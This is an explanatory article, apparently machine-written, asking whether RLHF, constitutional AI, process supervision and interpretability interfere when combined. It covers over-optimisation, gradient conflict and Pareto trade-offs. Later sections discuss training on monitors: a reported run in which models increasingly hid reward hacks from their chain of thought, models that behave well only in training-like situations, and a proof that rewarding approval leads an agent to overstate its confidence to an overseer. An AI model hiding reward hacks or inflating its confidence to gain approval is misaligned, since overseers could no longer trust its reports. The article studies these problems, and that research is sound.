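# Are safety techniques for language models mutually incompatible? RLHF, constitutional AI, interpretability and process supervision as competing optimisation targets

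## What do RLHF, constitutional AI, process supervision and interpretability each do?

AI developers usually apply more than one safety technique to the same language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. Constitutional AI replaces some or all of those people with an AI judge that applies written principles. Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning rather than only the result. Interpretability is a family of methods for finding out what a network's internal activity represents and does.

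Researchers disagree about how well these techniques work together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judged RLHF, its AI-feedback variant and interpretability-based interventions "largely compatible with each other" and easy to add to the usual training pipeline, but did not test this experimentally. Others argue that the techniques push a model's weights in different directions, or that training on a safety signal makes that signal unreliable as a check. Whether these objections hold depends on what each technique changes in a model.

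### From pretraining to post-training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that it may well follow a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Lambert (2025) gives a similar example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then drifts into internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives the name and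 the dates in office and stops. Developers call this further training post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

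### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF grew out of work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on tasks such as a backflip, where a numerical reward is hard to write down. They had people watch pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. They then fitted a second network, the reward model, to these choices and trained the agent to score highly on it. About an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours of this kind.

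In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI then used the same recipe, with small changes, for ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse response.

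To turn pairs into scores, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge prefers one to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

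Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training the reward model means finding the weights that make the recorded human choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

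$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one the person rejected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

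The scores that come out are a stand-in for human judgement, and a rough one. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some of them predicted the choices of the rest with about 70% accuracy. An optimiser that chases such scores hard enough will find responses that the reward model overrates, a failure that goes by the name of over-optimisation. RLHF therefore maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

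$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The policy is $\pi_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly divergence is penalised. For a given prompt, the optimal policy gives each response its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is one. A one-point lead in reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 at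 $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a third term, which rewarded the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, because plain RLHF had lowered its scores on some standard language tests. This early version of RLHF therefore optimised a weighted sum of partly conflicting aims.

As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes that combine supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning against automatic checks. In newer recipes, developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. RLHF no longer always requires new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, ends with an RLHF stage that uses scores from an existing open reward model.

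### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Instead of using labels, they wrote short principles in plain English, 16 for each of the method's two stages, and called them a constitution.

The first stage is self-critique with revision. It starts from a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful, so the model will help with nearly anything. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers tell the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then tell it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the plan. They ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time.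 Finally, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, sees both as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, together with a principle, for example one about which response a wise and polite person would be more likely to give. The researchers read off the probability that the feedback model assigns to each letter and rescale the two so that they add up to one. If $p$ is the resulting probability for A, the reward model's loss is

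$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[p\,\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)\Big], \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x,y_A) - r_\theta(x,y_B)$$

With $p = 1$, this is the RLHF loss above. Christiano and colleagues had already used this expression with a fractional value of $p$ in 2017, setting $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ whenever a person called two clips equally good. Although the judge is different, the KL-penalised objective after labelling is the same, and Bai and colleagues describe the rest of the pipeline as "exactly the same as RLHF".

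Constitutional AI therefore inherits the weaknesses of RLHF's form. Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation too, in models that answered most hostile prompts with reassuring boilerplate. The two methods were also never really rival algorithms. The 2022 reward model learned from one training set that combined 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, so any conflict between those labels would arise within a single reward model.

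Current versions follow the second stage less strictly. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings. It then trains the model on answers that a model wrote with the constitution in its prompt, but removes the constitution from the prompt during training. The last stage is 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which an AI judge checks each answer against the constitution. The judge's verdict is the reward, so there is no Bradley-Terry step, but the policy still moves towards whatever the judge scores highly. Lambert reports a related practice, in which a language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and grades responses against it.

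### Process supervision

RLHF and constitutional AI give one score to a whole response. For a problem that takes several steps, outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step of the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two, which DeepMind ran on school arithmetic.

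The solution below to the question "What is 16 divided by 64, in lowest terms?" goes wrong in the middle. The labels follow Uesato and colleagues' rules. Each step's outcome label is the verdict on the final answer, and its process label records whether everything so far is correct.

| Step of the solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 16 divided by 64 is the fraction 16/64. | 1 | 1 |
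| Both numbers contain a 6, so cross out the sixes. | 1 | 0 |
| The answer is 1/4. | 1 | 0 |

Crossing out digits gives the right answer here, but the reasoning is invalid because the same method wrongly turns 16/62 into 1/2. Reinforcement learning on the outcome would reward this solution in full and make the model more likely to cross out digits again. Process supervision withholds the reward at the second step, which shows where the mistake is.

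Since no program can reliably grade intermediate steps in prose, people have to do it, at least at first. Uesato and colleagues' annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 step labels. Six months later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, released a set of 800,000 from OpenAI, on harder problems. A process reward model learns to predict such labels by minimising

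$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i \log q_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big]$$

where $K$ is the number of labelled steps, $c_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $q_i$ is the predicted probability that it is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by the product $q_1 q_2 \cdots q_K$, the probability that every step is right. If a model gave the three steps above 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60, the solution would score 0.03, against a full 1 from a check of the answer.

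The two papers used these scores differently, which matters for any claim about what process supervision does to a model. Uesato and colleagues used them to train the policy. At each step, their system generated 96 candidate continuations and kept the highest-scoring one, and they then fine-tuned the model on the resulting solutions. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of many finished solutions, without changing the model that wrote them. Their paper is better known, but it contains no evidence about how reinforcement learning from step scores affects a policy.

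Outcome supervision has since become a standard way to train reasoning, under the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the mathematical answer matches or the code passes its tests. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, this signal arrives at the end and does not show where an error occurred. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing this method over RLHF because every prompt in the training data allowed such a check, which avoided the need for a noisy reward model. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) gives theoretical support for training without step labels, proving that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. The theorem covers how much data a learner needs, but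 not how either signal affects the honesty of the written reasoning.

### Interpretability

In interpretability, researchers study what happens inside the network while it processes text, whereas the techniques described so far use only the text itself. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state or activations, which contains the results of the model's processing up to that point.

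A probe is the simplest tool for reading them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced it as a way to study what individual layers contribute. Researchers collect hidden states $h$ for inputs whose answer they already know, such as statements they know to be true or false, and fit a small classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ belong to the probe, so fitting them does not change the language model. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with one probe after each layer, which shows where in the network a piece of information is readable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

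*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) looks for directions in a model's activation space that represent broad concepts such as honesty. To find one, the researchers run the same material through the model under two contrasting instructions, such as to be honest and to be dishonest, and record the activations. They then apply principal component analysis to the differences between the two sets to find the direction along which those differences vary most. This direction is the reading vector $v$, and the score of a new input with activations $h$ is the dot product $h^\top v$. Typically 5 to 128 examples are enough, and they need no labels for the concept.

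Zou and colleagues are careful about what such a score proves. Good predictions establish a correlation. For a causal claim one has to stimulate or suppress the activity and see the behaviour change. They call this second activity representation control, as opposed to representation reading, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the field along the same line. The plainest form of control adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model runs, with no training at all. Another form does train. Zou and colleagues attached small sets of extra weights to the model and fitted them to minimise, in essence,

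$$\big\lVert h' - (h + \alpha u)\big\rVert$$

where $h$ is the original model's activation, $h'$ the activation with the extra weights in place, $u$ the difference between the activations under two contrasting prompts, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. In this procedure the representation is no longer something researchers read. It is the target.

Much interpretability work studies models without using the findings to train them. For example, in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) ranked the neurons of trained reward models by average activation, set the most active tenth to zero and recorded how accuracy changed. They used the results only to explain the reward models.

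### Training signals and measurements

RLHF, constitutional AI and process supervision exist to supply training signals. Each produces a number that developers want the policy to raise, and each is thus an optimisation target by design. Interpretability exists to measure. The contrast is easy to see if one writes a possible reading into the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y) + \lambda\, m(h_\phi)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

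Here $h_\phi$ is the policy's internal activity as it processes the prompt and response, $m$ is a reading of that activity, such as a probe's estimate that the response is honest, and $\lambda$ is the weight developers give that reading. When $\lambda = 0$, they can compute $m$ as often as they like, but training does not use it. Rewarding the text may still change the activations and make the probe outdated, but the objective does not directly reward a high reading. When $\lambda > 0$, the objective rewards any change to the weights that raises the reading, whether the model has become more honest or its activations have only shifted to ones the probe classifies as honest.

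This formula doesn't cover every way a measurement can influence training. A developer who trains ten versions of a model and ships the one with the best probe score has optimised for that score, if weakly. Strictly, a held-out check is a measurement that nobody uses to train or select the model it measures. The same test applies to a chain of thought, which becomes a target under process supervision but remains a measurement if an overseer only reads it without scoring it.

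| Technique | What it scores | Who or what judges | What it puts under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A whole response, compared with others to the same prompt | People, through a reward model fitted to their choices | The finished response, as it looks to a reader |
| Constitutional AI | A whole response, against written principles | An AI model; in the 2022 version people still judged helpfulness | The finished response, above all to harmful requests |
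| Process supervision | Each step of the chain of thought | Human annotators, or a reward model fitted to their labels | The written reasoning |
| Interpretability | Activations inside the network | A probe or reading vector that researchers have fitted | Nothing directly while it only measures; the internal representations once its readings enter the loss |

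## What would it mean for two safety techniques to be incompatible?

Techniques that score different things can still interfere with one another, because the same weights produce a model's answers, written reasoning and internal activity. "Incompatible" can mean any of the five claims in the table, and people often offer evidence for one as if it settled another.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
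| The goals conflict | No model could meet both goals in full |
| The gradients conflict | At some point in training, a small step that improves one objective worsens the other |
| A later technique overwrites an earlier one | Training with the later technique removes some of the earlier one's effect |
| Training on a signal spoils it as a check | Once developers train on the signal, it reveals less about the property they care about |
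| The techniques fail in the same conditions | Where one gives no protection, the other gives none either |

The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, for example, mixes these claims together. It objects that AI labs apply RLHF or constitutional AI before reinforcement learning for capabilities, which it considers the wrong order. It argues that the early training removes obvious bad behaviour but leaves subtler kinds, which the later training then uses. Part of this objection is about order, but the rest is about whether a harmless-looking answer is still good evidence of a harmless model, and changing the order might not solve that problem.

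### Conflicting goals and the Pareto frontier

Two goals are incompatible in principle if no model, however trained, could fully meet both. They are incompatible in practice if such a model is possible but developers cannot build it with current methods, data or model sizes. Better training can remove a practical incompatibility, but if the goals are incompatible in principle, somebody has to decide how much of each to give up.

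The range of possible compromises is called the Pareto frontier. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition for language models. One setting of the weights dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A setting that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the frontier is the set of results that such settings produce. When one model can meet all the objectives, the frontier shrinks to a single point.

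For example, suppose a single number $x$ sets how fully a model answers, from $-1$ for a refusal to $1$ for a complete answer. Let the helpfulness loss be $(x-1)^2$ and the harmlessness loss $(x+1)^2$. Their sum, $2x^2 + 2$, is smallest at $x = 0$, a half-answer that meets neither goal and leaves each loss at 1. If developers weight helpfulness by $w$ and harmlessness by $1-w$, the optimum moves to $x = 2w - 1$. Changing $w$ moves the model along the frontier between refusal and a complete answer, but no value of $w$ brings both losses to 0.

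Now suppose that the helpfulness loss applies only to ordinary requests and the harmlessness loss only to dangerous ones, and that the model can distinguish the two. Both losses are 0 if it uses $x = 1$ for ordinary requests and $x = -1$ for dangerous ones. A single weight $a$ is enough for this. Let the model compute $x = as$, where $s$ is $1$ for an ordinary request and $-1$ for a dangerous one. Both losses become $(a-1)^2$, so $a = 1$ makes both 0. The obstacle was that the model lacked information about the type of request, and a larger model without that information would have done no better.

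Real prompts often give only partial information. A question about how a lock works may read the same whether it comes from a locksmith or a burglar. Suppose the two kinds of request are equally common and the wording points to the right kind with probability $q$. The best the model can do is to answer apparently ordinary requests with $x = 2q - 1$ and apparently dangerous ones with $x = 1 - 2q$. Each loss then averages

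$$q(2q-2)^2 + (1-q)(2q)^2 = 4q(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.5$ the wording is useless and each loss is 1, as before. At $q = 0.9$ each loss is 0.36, and adding weights cannot lower it. Whether two goals are incompatible in principle depends partly on the information available to the model and partly on whether the goals apply to different cases. If developers wanted both a full answer and a refusal to the same request, no cue would make the goals compatible. Impossibility theorems are claims of this strength about more realistic settings.

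Experiments show the best results that one training method reached with one size of model, which are rarely the true frontier. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) distinguishes choosing a point on such a trade-off curve from finding a training method that moves the whole curve towards lower losses. Developers who have only tried different weights have only chosen points on one curve, and they may have missed part of the frontier. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-task example with a well-balanced Pareto-optimal solution that no weighted sum of the losses can reach. A measured trade-off is therefore good evidence of incompatibility in practice but only weak evidence of it in principle.

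### What gradient conflict does and does not prove

The gradient of a loss gives how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves the weights a small distance in the opposite direction. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. A small enough step against one loss's gradient then raises the other loss.

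For example, a model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, might have losses $x^2$ and $(x+y)^2$. At the point $(1,-2)$, both losses are 1, and their gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(-2,-2)$ respectively. The dot product of the gradients is $-4$ and their cosine is about $-0.71$, so they conflict. We can compute the effect of a single step, here with a step size of 0.1 for the two gradient steps.

| Change from (1, −2) | New point | $x^2$ | $(x+y)^2$ |
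|---|---|---|---|
| Step to reduce $x^2$ alone | (0.8, −2) | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Step to reduce $(x+y)^2$ alone | (1.2, −1.8) | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| Add (−0.1, 0.2) | (0.9, −1.8) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Two goals can be compatible even when their gradients conflict. In this example, a gradient step on either loss increases the other, but both losses are 0 at the origin, and ordinary gradient descent on their sum reaches that point.

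The last row also shows that a step can improve both losses even when their gradients conflict. Chen and colleagues call a point Pareto critical if no such step exists. With two losses, this happens only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. In the helpfulness example without context, $x = 0$ is such a point, with gradients of $-2$ and $2$. Gradients can also agree when the goals conflict. At $x = 3$ in the same example, the gradients are 4 and 8, so reducing $x$ would lower both losses, although no single $x$ minimises both.

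Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients can still hinder training when one is much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than the gradients indicate. They illustrate this with two losses shaped like deep, curved valleys. The best joint solutions lie where the valleys meet, so the two objectives are compatible in principle, but in practice Adam, a standard training algorithm, stalls before reaching them.

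It is less clear how often conflict matters in real networks. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, counted conflicting gradients while training image models on several tasks or kinds of picture. Conflicts often became more common towards the end of training, while the loss kept falling. Models with many conflicts tended to perform poorly, as in early training, but below that level the number of conflicts was a weak guide to performance. This suggests that a raw count of conflicts is a poor measure of incompatibility, though the result may not carry over to RLHF because the models were trained on labelled images.

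Incompatibility is also hard to measure in language models, because two directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. A cosine near zero for a whole model is therefore poor evidence that two objectives don't affect each other. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from a model's safety-trained weights back to its pretrained ones. Over all the weights, the cosine was only about 0.006, even where the two were significantly correlated. In one part of a small Qwen model, counting only the 1,000 weights that safety training had moved most raised the cosine from 0.029 to 0.119.

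Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured gradient conflict separately in each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. A head can have conflicting gradients but little effect on the model's behaviour, so they multiplied the conflict by a second measure, which compares how much switching off the head changes general ability with how much it changes refusal behaviour. They then gave models the same safety training in different sets of heads. The scores below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

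| Heads trained | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| The quarter with the highest conflict scores | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| A random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| The quarter with the lowest conflict scores | 61.3 | 92.6 |

Most of the ability lost in full training clearly did not have to be lost, since a model could gain as much safety while losing far less. But training a random quarter of the heads also worked well, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads, regardless of their conflict scores. The method still caused some loss of ability, and on a Mistral model, training the low-conflict heads gave less safety than training the high-conflict ones (65.1 against 70.2). The experiment shows an incompatibility in practice that a better method reduces, but it does not show whether the remaining loss could be eliminated.

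### When later training overwrites earlier training

Developers usually apply techniques in stages, and a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved even when their goals are compatible. For example, with the losses $x^2$ and $(x+y)^2$, training on $x^2$ alone takes the model from $(1,-2)$ to $(0,-2)$, where $x^2$ is 0. Training on $(x+y)^2$ alone then takes it to $(1,-1)$, where $(x+y)^2$ is 0 but $x^2$ is back at 1. The schedule causes this problem, and training on the sum of the two losses avoids it. Repeating both stages also helps, leaving $x^2$ at 1/4 and then at 1/16. Repetition would not help with the helpfulness and harmlessness losses when there is no context, because whichever loss came last would reach 0 and leave the other at 4.

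The loss of a safety behaviour during later training therefore does not show that the two kinds of training have incompatible goals. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats safety training as a problem in continual learning, the field that studies how to learn tasks in sequence without losing the earlier ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) suggests something similar happens in released models. It tested 32 open models with 56 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, and concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety. However, released models differ in much besides their later training, so controlled tests of training order are better evidence.

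### When a training signal stops working as a check

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should train on a model's final output but never on the methods used to find out how it reached that output. He argues that training on those methods teaches the model to defeat them.

This claim concerns one signal used both for training and as a check, whereas the claims above concern two objectives. Once developers train on a signal, it is by definition no longer a held-out check. How much it still reveals after training is an open question that only experiments can settle. A model could both be honest and look honest to a probe, so the two goals do not conflict, but training on the probe's reading rewards only looking honest.

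Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not used in any product, that put pressure on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. During the run, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who counted only the hacks that the model mentioned would have found 89 in every 100 at the start and 64 at the end. That count would have fallen by 28% even if the model had hacked exactly as often as before.

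Keeping the signal out of the loss may not be enough to protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on a model's outputs can also make its reasoning look safer than its behaviour. It also reports two countermeasures that gave a Pareto improvement, so at least some of this damage is due to current methods.

### Why shared failures are a matter of redundancy

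Dung and Mai judged several of today's techniques largely compatible, but worried mainly that techniques might fail in the same cases. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only when all ten fail, independent failures would lead to harm in one case in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, harm occurs in 10% of cases, and nine of the ten add nothing.

If two safety techniques fail in the same cases, that is a serious weakness, but it doesn't make them incompatible, because neither makes the other work less well. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time. Both fail in 1% of cases if their failures are independent, and in 10% if they always fail together. Overlap can therefore make the second technique useless, but it can't make the pair worse than one technique alone. Interference can make the pair worse. If each technique raises the other's failure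 rate to 40%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 16% of cases, so removing one would reduce the failure rate to 10%.

RLHF and its AI-feedback variant are easy to combine but share nearly all the failure modes listed in Dung and Mai's analysis, which they call exploratory. Representation engineering and debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, share almost none, but it is unknown whether developers can combine them. Evidence that two techniques fail together should lead developers to look for a different kind of protection, but it gives them no reason to drop either technique.

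### One set of weights under several pressures

The best general argument for incompatibility is that a model has one set of weights with finite capacity, and every technique that trains the model changes those weights for its own purpose. Hu and colleagues prove a version of this for simple linear networks in which several tasks share one layer. If the layer has fewer units than there are tasks, the tasks cannot, in general, all reach their lowest loss. Chen and colleagues add that a weighted sum of conflicting objectives necessarily favours some over others, and that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in preference data. In tests of training algorithms, *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) found that the average agreement between a training step and the gradients of the individual losses fell as the number of losses grew.

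The best general reply is that large models have a lot of capacity, respond to context and may find solutions that several objectives share. Yu and colleagues note that an ordinary learning algorithm can in principle handle many tasks if the model receives a label identifying the task. Hu and colleagues show that competition ends in their linear networks once the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks. They also prove that a simple nonlinear network with $nk$ hidden units can exactly fit $n$ training examples for each of $k$ tasks. *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020) reports zero training loss on every task for large networks with some task-specific weights. Royer and colleagues found that joint training tended to help more in larger vision models. For one pairing, photographs with sketches, it hurt performance in smaller models and improved it in larger ones. Even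 *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* partly supports this reply, because steps that conflicted with no objective became easier to find as the number of weights grew.

The worked examples support the reply on capacity. The pressures $x^2$ and $(x+y)^2$ act on shared weights but have a common solution. For helpfulness and harmlessness, a single weight was enough once the model could distinguish the requests. Finite capacity is therefore a weak reason to expect incompatibility in principle, at least in large models. In practice, shared weights are a better reason, because training can stall before it reaches a common solution or overwrite one it has found.

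But the reply proves less about safety techniques than it may seem to. The networks in Hu and colleagues' theorem have a separate output for each task, so two tasks never have to share an answer, whereas RLHF and constitutional AI score the same response. If they favour different responses to the same prompt, and nothing in the prompt or the model's other information justifies the difference, the conflict is like that between $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$ without context, and extra width doesn't help.

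Using context as a remedy also has a drawback, because a model that can tell ordinary requests from dangerous ones may also be able to tell training from deployment. Dung and Mai give the example of a model that learns from honesty training to be honest only in situations like those in its training. All of its training losses could still be zero. In the small example, the two losses fix $x$ for ordinary and for dangerous requests, but $x$ can take any value in a situation that neither loss covers.

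## Has anyone proved that some safety goals cannot be met together?

Yes, researchers have proved this for a few precisely defined goals. They usually present the result as a trilemma, meaning three goals that no system can fully meet at once, although it may meet any two. Some trilemmas have a complete proof, while others are closer to an argument written in mathematical notation.

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice. The AI is less limited in computing power or information than the other two. Their main result is a fundamental trade-off in giving advice that helps the defender when the attacker can see it too. The conflict is between two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than between training methods.

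### Approval that depends on reported confidence

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study agents that must state their confidence before they act. A coding agent might report that it is 92% sure a change is correct, and a human or automatic overseer lets it proceed only if that figure is high enough. The agent has three goals. Maximum helpfulness means always choosing the action with the highest task reward. Calibration means that the reported confidence equals the true probability of success on every task. Full autonomy means that the overseer approves everything. They prove that no agent can achieve all three if, on some tasks, its highest-reward action is less reliable than the overseer requires.

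For the proof, suppose the overseer approves only actions with a reported confidence of at least 0.8, and the most rewarding action on some task succeeds with probability 0.7. An agent that is both maximally helpful and calibrated chooses that action and reports a confidence of 0.7. The overseer then refuses, so the agent does not have full autonomy. The agent can still meet any two of the goals by reporting honestly and accepting the refusal, overstating its confidence and going ahead, or choosing a more reliable but less rewarding action, if one exists.

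Put this way, the theorem mostly describes the purpose of an approval threshold. An overseer who never had to refuse an honest agent would not need a threshold, and full autonomy is not obviously a safety goal. The theorem also assumes nothing about how developers trained the agent. A related result in the same paper covers what happens when developers reward an agent both for accurate confidence and for getting approval.

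### How a bonus for approval distorts a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule $S(r,\omega)$ scores a forecast once the outcome is known, where $r$ is the reported probability of success and $\omega$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rule is strictly proper if, for every true probability $p$, the expected score is highest only at $r = p$. A forecaster who wants the highest expected score should then report exactly the probability they believe.

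Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected score is $-p(1-r) - (1-p)r$, which rises steadily with $r$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A forecaster who is 70% sure should then report 100%. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, squares the distance instead:

$$S(r,\omega) = -(r-\omega)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = -p(1-r)^2 - (1-p)r^2 = -(r-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

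The last term does not depend on the report, so the best report is $r = p$.

Now suppose the agent also earns a bonus for autonomy. Lovén and colleagues write its expected payoff as

$$V(r) = w_C\,\mathbb{E}[S] + w_A\,q(r)\,R$$

where $q(r)$ is the probability that the overseer approves after seeing report $r$, $R$ is the task reward, and $w_C$ and $w_A$ are the weights on calibration and autonomy. The simplest case is a bonus linear in the report, with $q(r) = r$ and $R = 1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

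$$-2w_C(r-p) + w_A = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = p + \frac{w_A}{2w_C}$$

With $w_C = 1$ and $w_A = 0.05$, an agent that is 70% sure does best by reporting 72.5%. If the probability of approval rises with the report along some other smooth curve $q$, the shift is approximately $w_A R\,q'(p)/(2w_C)$, where $q'(p)$ is the curve's slope at the honest report. Lovén and colleagues also use classical results on scoring rules to prove that adding any smooth bonus to a strictly proper rule makes it improper unless the bonus is the same for every report.

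A threshold produces larger distortions. Suppose the overseer approves only reports of at least 0.8, and approval gives the agent a bonus of 0.05. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.8 lowers the agent's expected score by $(0.8-0.7)^2 = 0.01$ but brings the 0.05 bonus, so the agent should overstate the probability.

| True probability | Cost of reporting 0.8 | Bonus minus cost | Best report |
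|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | None needed | Honest report already passes | 0.90 |

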